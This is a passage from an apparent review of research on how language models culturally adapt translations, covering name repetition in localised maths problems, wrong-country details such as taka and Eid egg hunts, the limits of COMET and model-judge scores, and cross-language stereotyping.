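| Language | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu | −0.293 | −0.269 | −0.286 |
| Sindhi | −0.250 | −0.233 | −0.289 |
| Bengali | −0.197 | −0.192 | −0.265 |
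| Hindi | −0.177 | −0.101 | −0.296 |
| Italian | −0.201 | −0.209 | −0.139 |
| Punjabi | −0.187 | −0.140 | −0.192 |
| Sicilian | −0.151 | −0.204 | −0.062 |

On average across the three models, the two Pakistani languages lost the most variety. The other differences are less regular, with Gemini producing both the largest fall, in Hindi, and the smallest, in Sicilian. Its falls in Sicilian and Italian are the only two that could plausibly be chance, since their 95% confidence intervals include zero. Entropy tends to be underestimated in small samples, but when the researchers corrected for this, the average fall grew from 0.206 to 0.250 bits.

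The average fall in entropy of a fifth of a bit combines many categories that barely changed with one that changed greatly. Entropy for personal names fell by 2.64 bits on average, which cuts the effective number of names to about a sixth of what it was. Names account for roughly half of the overall average. The next largest falls were 0.59 bits for life milestones and 0.46 for cooking and meals. The evidence for narrowing is strong for names but much weaker for culture in general, especially as many categories contained only a few cases.

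Less variety is sometimes harmless. Entropy for money fell by about 0.9 bits in Urdu and Sindhi but hardly changed in Hindi and Punjabi, possibly because in Urdu and Sindhi the models replaced both the dollar sign and the word "dollars" with the word for rupees. Giving every price in rupees does not disadvantage pupils in Pakistan.

The study also has no human translations for comparison. A teacher adapting 60 problems might reuse favourite names too, but would probably notice if Ali appeared three times on a single worksheet. The models could not detect such repetition because each prompt contained only one problem. Asking for the whole worksheet at once, or listing the names already used, might prevent much of the repetition, but Suchdev and Lovato tested only one prompt template.

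Models also show little variety when they write from scratch. *Which India Survives Translation?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Rettberg and Wigers had GPT-4o-mini write 11,800 stories for 236 nationalities. Nearly all the stories had the same underlying plot, in which the main character reconnects with a small community and settles a minor conflict peacefully.

### Taka in India and egg hunts at Eid

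Some adaptations used details from the wrong country. Bengali is the main language of both Bangladesh and the Indian state of West Bengal. The prompt specified pupils in India, but Suchdev and Lovato found that 77 of the 101 currency references in the Bengali versions (76.2%) were to the Bangladeshi taka. The Hindi versions always used Indian rupees. One Bengali version also replaced a Western song with "Amar Sonar Bangla", the national anthem of Bangladesh.

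The currency figure probably exaggerates the problem. Bengali speakers in India also call the rupee *taka*, and Indian banknotes use that word when giving their value in Bengali. The Bangladeshi currency sign, ৳, would be a clear mistake in a problem for Indian pupils, but the word would look normal to a child in Kolkata. Suchdev and Lovato do not report the sign and the word separately. They also compared translations using Google Translate, which may well turn the Bengali word into "taka" whichever country is meant. The song is somewhat better evidence, although Rabindranath Tagore wrote it in 1905, before Bangladesh existed, and Bengalis in India know it too.

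A Bengali-speaking annotator would probably have raised this question. The main annotator is a native speaker of Urdu and Sindhi who also speaks Hindi and Punjabi, and the second is a native speaker of Hindi who also speaks Punjabi and Urdu. Neither is proficient in Bengali, Italian or Sicilian, so for those languages they relied on the machine translations back into English and asked colleagues about unclear cases.

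The second annotator independently labelled 15% of the data. Chance-corrected agreement between the two annotators was 0.86 out of 1 overall and highest for Bengali, at 0.91. This is weak evidence that their labels were correct, because two people who depend on the same English version can easily agree about a language that neither of them can read.

The labels also record only what changed, so "localised" does not mean that the replacement was suitable. Suchdev and Lovato did not label suitability because they could not judge it reliably in seven languages, and they plan to survey native speakers of all seven.

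The evidence is firmer for a mistake in Urdu and Sindhi, the main annotator's own languages. One English problem involves an Easter egg hunt, which models turned into an "egg search competition on Eid". They replaced the Christian festival with a Muslim one, as the prompt seemed to require, but kept the egg hunt, which is not a traditional Eid custom. The arithmetic still works, so a teacher who checked only the sums would miss the mistake.

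This example shows why Davies wanted translators to consider culture-specific items as a set. "Eid" can reasonably replace "Easter" in many sentences, but an egg hunt does not belong with Eid. A teacher in Karachi might instead have the children count their *eidi*, the money relatives give them at the festival. Another option is to keep the egg hunt and say it takes place in another country.

The models may well have known enough to avoid this mistake. *TALES* (2025), a study of stories by language models, found stereotyped and inaccurate details in stories set in India. *Which India Survives Translation?* reports that the study then tested the models on the facts behind such mistakes and found that they mostly knew the facts but failed to use them while writing. The model that chose "stubbornness" in a multiple-choice test and then wrote about heart-eyed women failed in a similar way. If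 the models also know how Eid is celebrated, asking them to check whether each activity belongs to its festival could help them find errors like the eggs.

### Recipes with the wrong country in the title

In *Cultural Adaptation of Recipes* (2024), Cao and colleagues tested how well GPT-4 and other systems adapt recipes between Chinese and English. GPT-4 adapted Chinese recipes into English well, but fell short of human experts when adapting English recipes into Chinese.

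*Can LLMs Cook Jamaican Couscous?* (Carichon, Rampa and Farnadi, 2026) compared recipes by eight open models with human versions of the same dishes. A typical task was to write a Jamaican version of Moroccan couscous. People who wrote such recipes kept nearly all of the core ingredients and added Jamaican ones. The models kept fewer, and in the published example the model's couscous was mostly Jamaican. Across all the dishes, the models relied heavily on onion, garlic, salt, pepper, oil, sugar and flour, which are common to almost all cuisines.

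People also changed a dish more when the two countries were culturally further apart, while the models changed dishes a great deal whatever the country. Even when the prompt named the country, 15% to 40% of the recipe titles that mentioned a country had the wrong one, depending on the model. Common mistakes were China for Taiwan or Japan, and Morocco for Tunisia. Larger and newer models did no better than the others, though none of the eight was among the strongest of its time.

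These models received only the name of a dish, so they had no original recipe to be faithful to. The experiment therefore shows more about what a model produces when asked for a "Jamaican version" than about how it rewrites an existing text. Still, the mistakes resemble those in the maths problems, where models also replaced the obvious markers and sometimes picked a neighbouring country.

### Choosing the substitutes in advance

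One way to avoid such mistakes is to have people choose the substitutes. Azime, Belay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Culture Gap*, did this for maths problems in 18 languages, most of them African. Volunteers compiled lists of local names, organisations and currencies. A model identified these kinds of items in each English problem, and software replaced them with entries from the lists. The model then translated the result, using the original problem and its ordinary translation as a guide.

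Human annotators judged more of these versions valid than versions Gemini 1.5 Pro produced when asked directly to localise. When a name had no obvious local equivalent, the direct request often produced an ordinary translation with nothing adapted. The lists also let the researchers control details that a model might overlook. For example, they used only unisex names so that a substitution could not give a girl a boy's name. Software could also draw names from a list without repeating any, which would prevent the narrowing that Suchdev and Lovato found.

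The method works only for items that are easy to swap. Azime and colleagues left out food and animals because replacing them tended to produce sentences that made no sense in context. The model also sometimes misclassified an organisation, such as "Dr. Wertz's School", as a person and replaced it with the wrong kind of name.

Even a correct substitution can make a story implausible. In a Swahili example, Mandy's debt to Benedict of $100 at 2% interest a month becomes a debt of 100 shillings between Camari and Julani. The calculation is unchanged, but 100 Kenyan shillings is worth less than one US dollar, and few people would charge monthly interest on that. Converting the sum would make the story believable but change the numbers, which a maths problem usually has to keep.

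A list of culture-specific items also has to represent the country fairly. Sahoo, Brahma and Desarkar (2025), in *DIWALI*, compiled 8,817 such items from all 36 Indian states and union territories, then had seven small open models adapt American maths problems for India. The adaptations drew on some regions much more than others and were superficial.

The researchers score a model by the share of its replacements that appear on a list of Indian items. A model that changes muffins, Christmas and beer to paratha, Diwali and ginseng scores two out of three, because ginseng is not on the list. The score depends heavily on which list is used. Counting only exact matches, the same Llama-2 7B adaptations scored 0.855 with the researchers' own list and 0.005 with an older list of 615 items. The score also treats each replacement separately, so if Eid is on the list, a model would get credit for replacing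 Easter with Eid even if it kept the Easter eggs.

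## Whether quality scores can tell adaptation from distortion

Checking replacements against a list, as Sahoo and colleagues did, is a crude way to score an adaptation. Most researchers instead score translations with either a program such as COMET, which compares whole sentences, or a language model. These methods are more flexible, but they can give a high score to a mistranslation or a low score to a good adaptation.

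### How the scores work

COMET is a neural network trained on translations and people's ratings of them. It takes the source text, the new translation and a human reference translation, turns each into a list of numbers, and predicts the rating a person would give. Scores usually fall between 0 and 1. A related program, CometKiwi, doesn't use a reference, and another, XCOMET, also marks likely errors. Older measures such as BLEU count the words and phrases that a translation shares with the reference.

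A model judge is a language model that follows written instructions for scoring. In CanMT, the test set of sentences from novels, GPT-5-nano used a description of what each score meant and returned a numerical score with a reason for it.

Suppose the reference is "Priya made gujiya for Holi." A translator working on a picture book might write "Priya made sweets for the spring festival", while a poor system might write "Priya made necklaces for the spring sale." Both depart from the reference in the same two places. COMET has no input for the intended reader, so its score cannot reflect that the picture book needed a change. A model judge can have the brief in its prompt, but it also needs the information that gujiya is a sweet.

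A bad translation can also score highly because it stays close to the source. In *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several scores on 1,444 English translations of Chinese social media posts. One post asks what something cost, using the word for "metre" as slang for money. The literal translation, "Teacher, how many meters of this did you buy?", received 0.880 from XCOMET.

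Translations with severe errors had an average XCOMET score of 0.743, compared with only 0.568 for those without errors. The researchers attribute this to the worst errors often being literal translations. However, across the whole set, XCOMET scores had a very slight positive correlation with human ratings, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the metric rewards the worst translations. It is safer to conclude that the scores were almost unrelated to quality on this kind of text.

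Adaptation can lower a score even when people prefer the result. When Merx and colleagues added instructions about audience and tone, XCOMET scores fell in all five of their main languages, by 0.014 to 0.049, while their model judge's scores rose. The two sets of scores differed most for conversations and social media, partly because the reference translations were rather formal, so a casual French message loses marks for its tone.

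Kayano and Sugawara (2025), in *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment*, found a similar conflict with texts for investors from 33 Japanese companies. Experts and users gave the highest ratings to English versions from a language model given instructions about purpose, readers and style, placing them above the companies' own official translations. But the automatic score, which used no reference translation, was higher for a conventional translation system.

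COMET scores give some indication of whether a translation has rendered a cultural expression correctly. Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.45 between the scores and human judgments of correctness, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. BLEU's correlation was 0.30.

One of their examples also shows that human labels can be doubtful. The Chinese idiom 吃软不吃硬 describes someone who gives way to kindness but not to pressure. COMET gave a score of 0.83 to a translation containing "better to persuasion than force", which the researchers count as an error. That wording seems close to the idiom's meaning, so COMET's score may be justified.

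### Five prompts for Japanese and English dialogue

In *Prompt-Based Interventions and Evaluation Challenges in Culturally Aware Dialogue Translation*, Fong and Hayashi (2026) compared COMET scores with a close reading of translations by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. The model translated casual chats and business conversations from Japanese to English and from English to Japanese. Each of the four sets had 99 to 140 dialogues.

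The plain prompt was a direct prompt. The other four added an instruction to keep the dialogue coherent from one turn to the next, either alone or with further information. The formality instruction described the conversation as colloquial or business, and the culture instruction asked for a translation that suited a Japanese or North American audience. These are the average COMET scores:

| Dialogues | Plain | Coherence | Coherence and formality | Coherence and culture | All three |
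|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual, Japanese to English | 0.797 | 0.806 | 0.798 | 0.796 | 0.796 |
| Casual, English to Japanese | 0.727 | 0.791 | 0.803 | 0.805 | 0.776 |
| Business, Japanese to English | 0.831 | 0.830 | 0.822 | 0.820 | 0.817 |
| Business, English to Japanese | 0.773 | 0.762 | 0.756 | 0.736 | 0.736 |

Naming the target culture helped only with casual dialogue from English into Japanese. There, the coherence instruction raised the score by 0.064, and the culture instruction added only another 0.014. Mentioning formality instead of culture added almost as much. Business dialogue scored highest with the plain prompt in both translation directions.

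These averages leave out failed translations, such as those with missing lines or with Japanese written in Latin letters. When casual dialogue was translated into Japanese, 70% of translations passed this filter with the plain prompt and 87% with the culture prompt. For business dialogue, the share fell from 92% to 72%. The columns therefore compare partly different sets of dialogues, and they understate both the benefit of the culture prompt for casual dialogue and its harm to business dialogue.

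In one business dialogue, a speaker says that he was born in Japan but lived abroad because of his father's job. The other speaker asks, in Japanese, where he went. With most prompts the model wrote "Wow, where did you go?", which scored 0.948. With all three instructions it wrote "Wow, where did you move to?", which scored only 0.847. The second version suits a conversation about a family living abroad, and Fong and Hayashi consider it better than the human reference, "Oh, where did you go?" They applied COMET to each turn separately, so the previous line did not affect the score.

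The richer prompt did not always lower the COMET score. In another exchange, where the Japanese speaker gives a deferential yes, "Yes, I do" scored 0.830, and "Yes, I believe I do", from the prompt with all three instructions, scored 0.921. The second version is closer to the speaker's manner, but it is also closer to the reference, "Yes I believe so." An adaptation can therefore score higher when the human translator happened to make a similar one.

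In a third, more worrying example, a speaker says 御社, a respectful term for the listener's company. The plain prompt produced "your company" and scored 0.910. The coherence and culture prompt produced "our company", which wrongly refers to the speaker's own business, and scored 0.915. COMET did not penalize this error, although it scored a better choice of verb a tenth of a point lower in an earlier example.

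Quality scores are also harder to interpret when the model restructures a conversation. The model sometimes split a long turn into several short ones, which often sounded more natural. But COMET scores each line against the matching line of the reference, so an extra line can misalign the lines after it. The model also moved information into earlier turns, where it sometimes contradicted what the speakers knew at that point. A low score could reflect either the more natural turns or the misplaced information.

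### Errors that share a label

The researchers then looked for errors in the dialogues with the highest and lowest COMET scores. About half the turns in the high-scoring dialogues were free of errors, compared with 23% in the low-scoring ones. COMET could therefore separate very poor translations from more usable ones, but even the high-scoring dialogues contained many errors.

They sorted the errors with MQM-Chat, a scheme for translated conversation. "Unnatural style" accounted for 41% of all errors and 46% of those in translations into Japanese. Mistranslation came next, at 28%. Categories designed for dialogue, such as inconsistency between turns, made up less than 5%.

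Most of the cultural problems were classed as "unnatural style", although they had little in common. One was a word-for-word Japanese translation of "Oh cool, do you speak Japanese then?", which sounds foreign. Another was the use of "yeah" for several Japanese words that listeners use to show agreement, understanding or polite attention. This can make an attentive listener sound bored.

Fong and Hayashi found that the mix of errors hardly changed from prompt to prompt, and concluded that prompts affected the number of errors more than the kind. The broad label "unnatural style" weakens this conclusion, because a prompt could correct the honorifics but make the replies more repetitive, leaving the count for that label the same. They recommend using several annotators in future, since they have no measure of how much a second person would have agreed with their labels.

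### How often judges agree with people

Several studies measure agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares how two raters order each pair of translations. Tau is the number of pairs they put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If one rater ranks three translations A, B, C and another ranks them A, C, B, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so tau is (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

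Other studies use Pearson's correlation, written *r*, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It tends to be higher than tau for the same data. With bell-shaped scores, a tau of 0.39 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.57. These are the main results for model judges:

| Study | Judge | What it scored | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | GPT-5-nano | Cultural adaptation | tau 0.39 |
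| Yuan and colleagues | GPT-5-nano | Fidelity | tau 0.46 |
| Singh and colleagues | Mixtral | Naturalness | tau 0.63 |
| Singh and colleagues | Mixtral | Content preservation | tau 0.39 |
| Merx and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | Meaning | *r* 0.73 to 0.87 |
| Merx and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | Adaptedness | *r* 0.54 to 0.82 |
| Yao and colleagues | GPT-4o | Clarity of the cultural item | *r* 0.96 |

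In CanMT, two professional bilingual raters agreed on cultural adaptation with a tau of only 0.42. Ignoring ties, that means they put about 71% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The judge's tau was nearly as high, at 0.39, but it was calculated on easier cases. CanMT first dropped every translation on which the two raters differed by more than two points, so the comparison favors the judge.

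The scoring guide may partly explain why human raters disagree. Top marks for cultural adaptation require a translation to suit the target culture perfectly while "perfectly retaining" the core cultural elements. If a translator replaces gujiya with hot cross buns, one rater could reward the familiar food and another could penalise the loss of the Indian one, both in keeping with the guide.

When Yuan and colleagues had GPT-5-nano score about 1,400 translations again, its new scores for cultural adaptation correlated only partly with the old ones (tau = 0.62). DeepSeek-V3.2's scores correlated with the original ones at 0.49, and Grok-4.1's at 0.58. The researchers take this as evidence that their results do not depend on which model does the scoring. The correlations do suggest that the models share some standard, but they could also share the same mistakes.

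In the study of *Friends* scripts, the judge's scores matched people's much better on naturalness than on content preservation, the score closest to faithfulness. Singh and colleagues call both correlations strong, but they count anything above 0.3 as strong. They checked the judge on 100 dialogues, all by Llama-2 70B, the model that changed the scripts least. The check therefore doesn't show how well the judge would have spotted distortions by the two models that changed more. The judge's perfect agreement with people on offensiveness is also weaker evidence than it seems, because almost nothing in those scripts was offensive.

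The very high figure from Yao and colleagues comes from 200 English-to-Chinese translations by eight systems. One native speaker rated them, and the study's annotators were also its authors. The researchers do not specify whether they correlated scores for individual translations or average scores for each system. They probably used averages, because even BLEU reached 0.86 against the same human ratings. Averages are much easier to match, especially when some systems are far worse than others, so the result does not show that GPT-4o could reliably judge a single sentence.

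Newer models may not have solved the problem either. Qiu and colleagues had people sort social media translations into four grades, with equal numbers in each, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. GPT-5.5 gave the same grade as people 37% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 46% of the time. Merx and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on meaning as well as the smaller Gemini 3 Flash did, but slightly less well on adaptedness.

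Missing cultural knowledge may explain some of these failures. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, matched the human grade for 32% of the social media translations on its own and 44% when given short notes about the slang. But Qiu and colleagues generated the notes in their training data with a model that had seen the human grades. If they generated the test notes the same way, those notes may have revealed part of the answer.

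Model judges can also overrate superficial adaptation. Sahoo and colleagues asked five people from different parts of India to rate the cultural relevance of adapted maths problems from 0 to 5. Their two model judges scored the adaptations about 0.5 to 2.5 points higher than the people did, perhaps because the models gave too much weight to swapped names. The judges, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral 7B, were also among the seven models whose adaptations they scored.

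### What small differences between prompts can show

An unreliable judge can still be useful for comparing averages, because random errors tend to cancel out. Suppose a judge's score for one sentence is typically wrong by one point in either direction. Over CanMT's 1,470 sentences, the uncertainty in the average would be about 1/√1470, or 0.03 points, and the uncertainty in the difference between two prompts about 0.04. GPT-4o's gain of 0.33 in naturalness under the communicative prompt is far larger than that, but its gain of 0.02 in cultural adaptation is smaller.

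If a judge gives higher scores to wording that resembles the reference, it will consistently mark down fresh solutions, and averaging over more sentences will not remove this error. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026), a study of meme translation, cites evidence that judges may penalise creative literary solutions, and notes that researchers rarely check for this. Removing the reference is not an easy remedy, since in CanMT, agreement with people on cultural adaptation fell from 0.39 to 0.36 without it.

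This problem is especially likely with a prompt that encourages adaptation, because the prompt changes the features that a judge may be biased about. A large, consistent gain in score probably means that the prompt changed the text, but people still have to determine whether the change was an improvement. In the dialogue study, it is doubtful that the gain shows even that the text changed, because the culture instruction raised the score by only 0.014, about a seventh of what one line lost when "go" became "move to".

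Using automatic scores to judge single translations is even riskier. In their study of *Dream of the Red Chamber*, Wang and Di found extremely weak correlations between four automatic scores and human ratings of individual passages. Translations with similar scores often received quite different human ratings. A publisher could use these scores to rule out a very poor system, but not to decide which of two versions of a page to print.

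### What a better test would record

A sound test would start with a written brief. Kayano and Sugawara recommend telling evaluators the purpose, audience and style of the translation, then choosing and weighting the error categories to match. In a financial report, a wrong figure would be serious and a stiff sentence might matter little, but a stiff sentence might matter a lot in an advertisement. They also suggest asking experts or users whether the translation works for its audience, because a list of errors might not show this.

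Faithfulness and cultural fit need separate scores, and probably separate raters. Only someone who can read both texts can judge faithfulness. But a bilingual rater already knows what gujiya is and may not notice that the translation leaves other readers confused. Readers from the target culture who see only the translation can better judge fit. Neither group should know which prompt produced which version.

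The test would also need a record of every addition, omission and substitution. For the Japanese office emails, part of it might look like this:

| Change | Type | Cultural fit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First names become surnames | Substitution | Better | Unchanged, since they identify the same people |
| Thanks in advance for agreeing disappear | Omission | Probably better | Slightly worse, since the original presses for a yes |
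| "My failure to check properly" appears | Addition | Perhaps better | Worse, since the writer now admits a fault |

A single score would blend these changes together. With a record, the sender could accept the surnames and reject the confession.

Researchers have tried parts of this design. Merx and colleagues come closest, with separate scores for meaning and adaptedness, but the same person gave both scores. The raters also marked errors in each translation as minor or major but did not sort them by type, so an invented apology and a badly mistranslated noun could receive the same mark.

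For *Cultivar* (2026), a set of test sentences that a model localised, annotators compared the two versions of each sentence and could keep the new one, edit it or restore the original. Their choices directly record which adaptations people from the target culture reject, although a decision about a whole sentence does not always show which detail they objected to. The audit of maths problems by Suchdev and Lovato followed individual details, but it started from a list of details in the English text, so it could detect omissions but not additions.

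Others have trained judges on human ratings. *Beyond Literal Translation* (2026) describes a judge that scores "cultural effectiveness", or how well a social media translation resonates with its readers. Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 13,000 rated translations, and it then matched the human grade 45% of the time, nearly as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro. The human grades combine accuracy, cultural appropriateness and formatting, so a judge trained on them cannot identify translations that read well but change the meaning. Training on separate ratings for each quality might make this possible.

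Researchers could test any such judge by planting errors in good translations while keeping the language fluent. They might add an apology, change "your company" to "our company", or put an egg hunt into a story about Eid. A judge that still rated these versions highly for faithfulness would be unsuitable for comparing adaptation prompts, even if its average scores closely matched human ratings elsewhere.

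## Evidence of stereotyping and unequal treatment of cultures

A stereotype may show up only across many texts, like the repeated names in the maths problems, so a judge that catches an invented apology or a misplaced egg hunt can still miss it. A hundred Indian characters who are all Hindu, vegetarian and about to get married would give a false picture of India, even if every sentence about them were plausible.

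Researchers often call such faults cultural bias, but the term covers at least three harms that need different tests.

| Harm | What goes wrong | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | A group appears mainly through a few stock traits | Collect many texts about the group, look for traits that recur, and check whether the source contained them |
| Defaulting | One culture passes as normal while others need a label | Name no culture and see whose version the result most resembles |
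| Unequal quality | Some cultures get worse work | Set the same task for each culture and compare the errors |

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. It might translate into Hindi as accurately as into French but still stereotype Indian characters, for example by portraying every grandmother as a cook.

Translation researchers have mainly measured unequal quality and gender stereotypes, though Singh and colleagues also scored stereotyping in the adapted *Friends* scripts. Most evidence on defaulting, and much of the evidence on national stereotypes, comes from stories that models wrote from scratch or from their answers to surveys. This evidence applies only partly to translation, because the source already supplies the plot and characters. It is most relevant when a prompt asks for adaptation, because a model replacing Easter or Emily must choose the new festival or name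 itself.

### Children's stories for 193 nationalities

The largest of these studies is *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had five models write children's stories in English on 125 topics, such as corruption and recognition, for children of 193 nationalities. Each model wrote about 120,000 stories. The researchers wanted to know whether a story for an Indian child differed in plot and values from one for an American child, or only replaced baseball with cricket.

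They tested this by removing words:

1. They scored how strongly each word was associated with each nationality.
2. They trained a separate program to identify a story's nationality. On stories by GPT-4o Mini it scored 0.968 out of 1, compared with 0.005 for guessing.
3. They masked the 1% of words most associated with each nationality, then 2%, and so on, until the program did no better than guessing.
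4. They checked whether the masked stories shared more phrases across nationalities than the originals did.

The score in the first step is called normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = log[p(w, c) / (p(w) × p(c))] / −log p(w, c)

In a simple version that counts stories, p(w) is the share of all stories that contain the word, p(c) is the share written for the nationality, and p(w, c) is the share that meet both conditions. Suppose 1% of the stories are for Indian children, and "diya" appears in half of those and nowhere else. Then p(w) and p(w, c) are both 0.005, and the score is about 0.87. If "school" appears in half of the stories for every nationality, its score is 0.

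The program could only guess once the researchers had masked 9% of the distinct words used by Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, 11% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o Mini, and 17% for Llama 3.1 8B. Its accuracy fell more slowly when they masked random words. One remaining phrase, "there lived a young boy named" followed by a masked word, appeared for all 193 nationalities.

Bhatt and colleagues conclude that the models mostly inserted cultural markers into a generic story. But the program had learned from complete stories, so masking the names removed the clues it relied on. A program trained on masked stories might have found subtler differences. The stories also shared little wording. For GPT-4o Mini, two stories on the same topic for different nationalities shared 1.6% of their four-word sequences before masking and 2.1% afterwards. This is a poor measure of how similar the plots were, because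 two stories can tell the same plot in different words.

The researchers also compared the markers with SeeGULL, a collection of national stereotypes rated by people, and report that markers for 19 countries were offensive on average. Most of these countries were in the Global South, especially Africa and West Asia. The markers included "violent" for Syria, "beggar" for Bangladesh and "unreliable" for the Gambia.

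That finding comes from GPT-4o Mini's stories and covers only markers that matched an entry in SeeGULL, which were less than 2% of the markers for any country. Only 61 countries had a match, and for 42 of them the matches were neutral or inoffensive on average. Syria and Tunisia had the highest offensiveness score, 3.667 on a scale that goes up to 5, but a single word rated by three people could produce that score. With other models, Rwanda or Yemen had the highest score. The method also ignores context, so a story about a child who helps a beggar counts the same as one that calls Bangladeshis beggars.

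All five models date from 2023 to early 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them. The generic plots also matter less for translation, because a translation should keep the original plot. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that changing only the markers may be right when the aim is to preserve content. The choice of markers is more worrying, because a model that moves a story from Leeds to Dhaka could draw on the same associations.

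### What Indian readers marked as wrong

*TALES* had people in India check model-written stories set in their own area, because word lists cannot show whether a detail is false or merely overused. The 108 annotators came from 71 cities, towns and villages. Each read five stories, in English or one of 13 Indian languages, and marked anything that misrepresented the area. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the stories. The annotators found at least one problem in 88% of the 540 stories, and an average of 5.4 per story.

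Stereotypes were only one of seven types of problem, which also included errors of spelling, geography and logic. The researchers had developed these categories by showing GPT-4's stories to a smaller group of readers. One reader objected to the stereotype that filter coffee is a staple of "every South Indian household", since many people there prefer tea. Other examples were plain mistakes. A reader pointed out that one story called an aunt *phuphaji*, which means the husband of one's father's sister, and another story had a temple priest called Father Thomas.

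The 88% figure is hard to interpret because nobody marked stories by human writers in the same way. Each story had only one annotator, whose task was to look for faults. Some prompts, such as one about a tourist who learns unfamiliar traditions from a local family, also invited clichés that an Indian novelist might not have entirely avoided either.

The comparisons between stories are more informative and show unequal quality within India, which an average score for the country would hide. The number of problems per story was 56% higher in Hindi, Bengali, Nepali and Tamil than in English, and about four times as high in languages with less training text, such as Odia and Sindhi. Much of the increase came from language errors, which would also affect translations into those languages. Stories set in small towns had about one more problem than those set in large cities.

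A model can also avoid mistakes by being vague. Llama 3.3 70B had the fewest problems per story but also the fewest culture-specific items, about 46. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 87 and got a smaller share of them wrong (4.5%, compared with 8.6% for Llama). Counting only errors favors vague phrases such as "sweets for the spring festival" over attempts to describe gujiya and Holi, so evaluations should also count correct details.

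### A prompt that forbids clichés

In *Metaphors We Compute By*, Chang, Qu and Li (2026) asked Gemini 3 Flash for metaphors about time, death, success, family and freedom. Each prompt named the United States, Japan, China, India or Brazil, or no country, and told the model to avoid "tourist clichés and shallow stereotypes". They ran each prompt 20 times and required answers in English.

Of the 20 answers about death in India, 17 used the same image of a clay pot shattering and the air inside it rejoining the sky. The image comes from Advaita Vedanta, a school of Hindu philosophy. Most answers about death in China described a fallen leaf returning to its roots.

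Neither image is insulting, and either could work well in a poem, but repeating them makes one school of Hindu thought stand for a country that also has about 200 million Muslims. The model may have interpreted the ban on clichés as excluding the Taj Mahal but not a philosophical image. It also had no access to its earlier answers, like the models that Suchdev and Lovato tested. The researchers did not try the prompt without the ban, so the ban may have helped a little.

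Some other combinations produced much more varied metaphors. Those for success in India included stepwells, handwoven cloth and musical training, and were more varied than those for success in the United States.

Chang and colleagues also tested for an American default. They turned the metaphors into lists of numbers and measured whether metaphors written with no country in the prompt were closer to the American ones or to those for each other country. In six of the 20 comparisons, the unlabelled metaphors were significantly closer to the American ones. In two they were closer to another country's, and in 12 there was no significant difference. The American default was clearest for death and absent for family. The requirement to write in English may also have made the unlabelled metaphors more similar to the American ones.

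### Stereotypes that cross between languages

A model trained on many languages may learn a prejudice in one and repeat it in another. *Multilingual Large Language Models Leak Human Stereotypes across Language Boundaries* (Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues, 2025) tests for this in English, Russian, Chinese and Hindi. The researchers asked people in the United States, Russia, China and India how their society saw groups such as immigrants, feminists and housewives. Participants rated each group on 16 pairs of opposite traits, such as poor and wealthy. The researchers kept answers from 151 people after quality checks.

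They then measured how strongly three models linked the same traits and groups in each language. For GPT-3.5, they asked it to choose between two traits as the theme of a story. They used a statistical model to test whether, for example, American opinions helped predict GPT-3.5's associations in Hindi, after controlling for Indian opinions and for results from a model trained only on Hindi.

GPT-3.5 showed seven significant links of this kind, most often from English to other languages. In Chinese, it associated immigrants with being threatening and dishonest, as American and Russian participants tended to, although the Chinese participants viewed immigrants quite favourably. Some links were positive or neutral. In English and Russian, for instance, the model associated several groups more strongly with religion, apparently because of Hindi's influence.

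These effects were small, and the study cannot show what caused them. The researchers could not retrain GPT-3.5 without one of its languages, so they used much smaller and older models to estimate what it would have learned from a single language. They also did not ask GPT-3.5 to translate. If the associations affected its choice of words, a neutral English sentence about immigrants might become slightly hostile in Chinese, but testing this would require comparing the two sentences.

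Newer work suggests that the same model can be biased in one language and not in another. In *Lost in Translation* (2026), three models strongly preferred the stereotype that an elderly woman needs help with a smartphone when the test was in English. When the test was translated, the preference remained in some languages and reversed in others. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which a grandson struggles with a taxi app and ignores his grandfather's advice. When asked who was uncomfortable with the phone, a model correctly answered "grandson" in English, Spanish and Turkish, but answered "grandfather" in Dutch. Developers who check a translation model for bias only in English could easily miss bias in other languages.

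Translating the English tests is not enough either. The survey *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2025) notes that they lack categories that matter elsewhere, such as caste. A model could therefore pass a Hindi translation of an American test without being tested on caste.

### What naming a country does to a model's answers

Many adaptation prompts rely on a country's name to tell the model what readers are like. Tao, Viberg and colleagues ran the best-known test of this idea in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), which they later extended to models from 2024. They asked five OpenAI models ten questions from international values surveys, on subjects such as happiness, trust and respect for authority. The models answered both as an average human being and as an average person born and living in each of 107 countries and territories.

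The researchers then placed the answers on a map with two axes. One runs from concern with survival to self-expression, and the other from traditional to secular values. They measured a model's error as the straight-line distance from a country's real position:

d = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²)

When the prompt named no country, the models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o, for example, was at a distance of 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

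Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeated the test with five models whose weights anyone can download. These are some of the average distances from both studies, where a lower number is better:

| Model | Tested by | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Tao and colleagues | 3.35 | 2.83 |
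| GPT-4 | Tao and colleagues | 2.69 | 1.65 |
| GPT-4o | Tao and colleagues | 2.42 | 1.57 |
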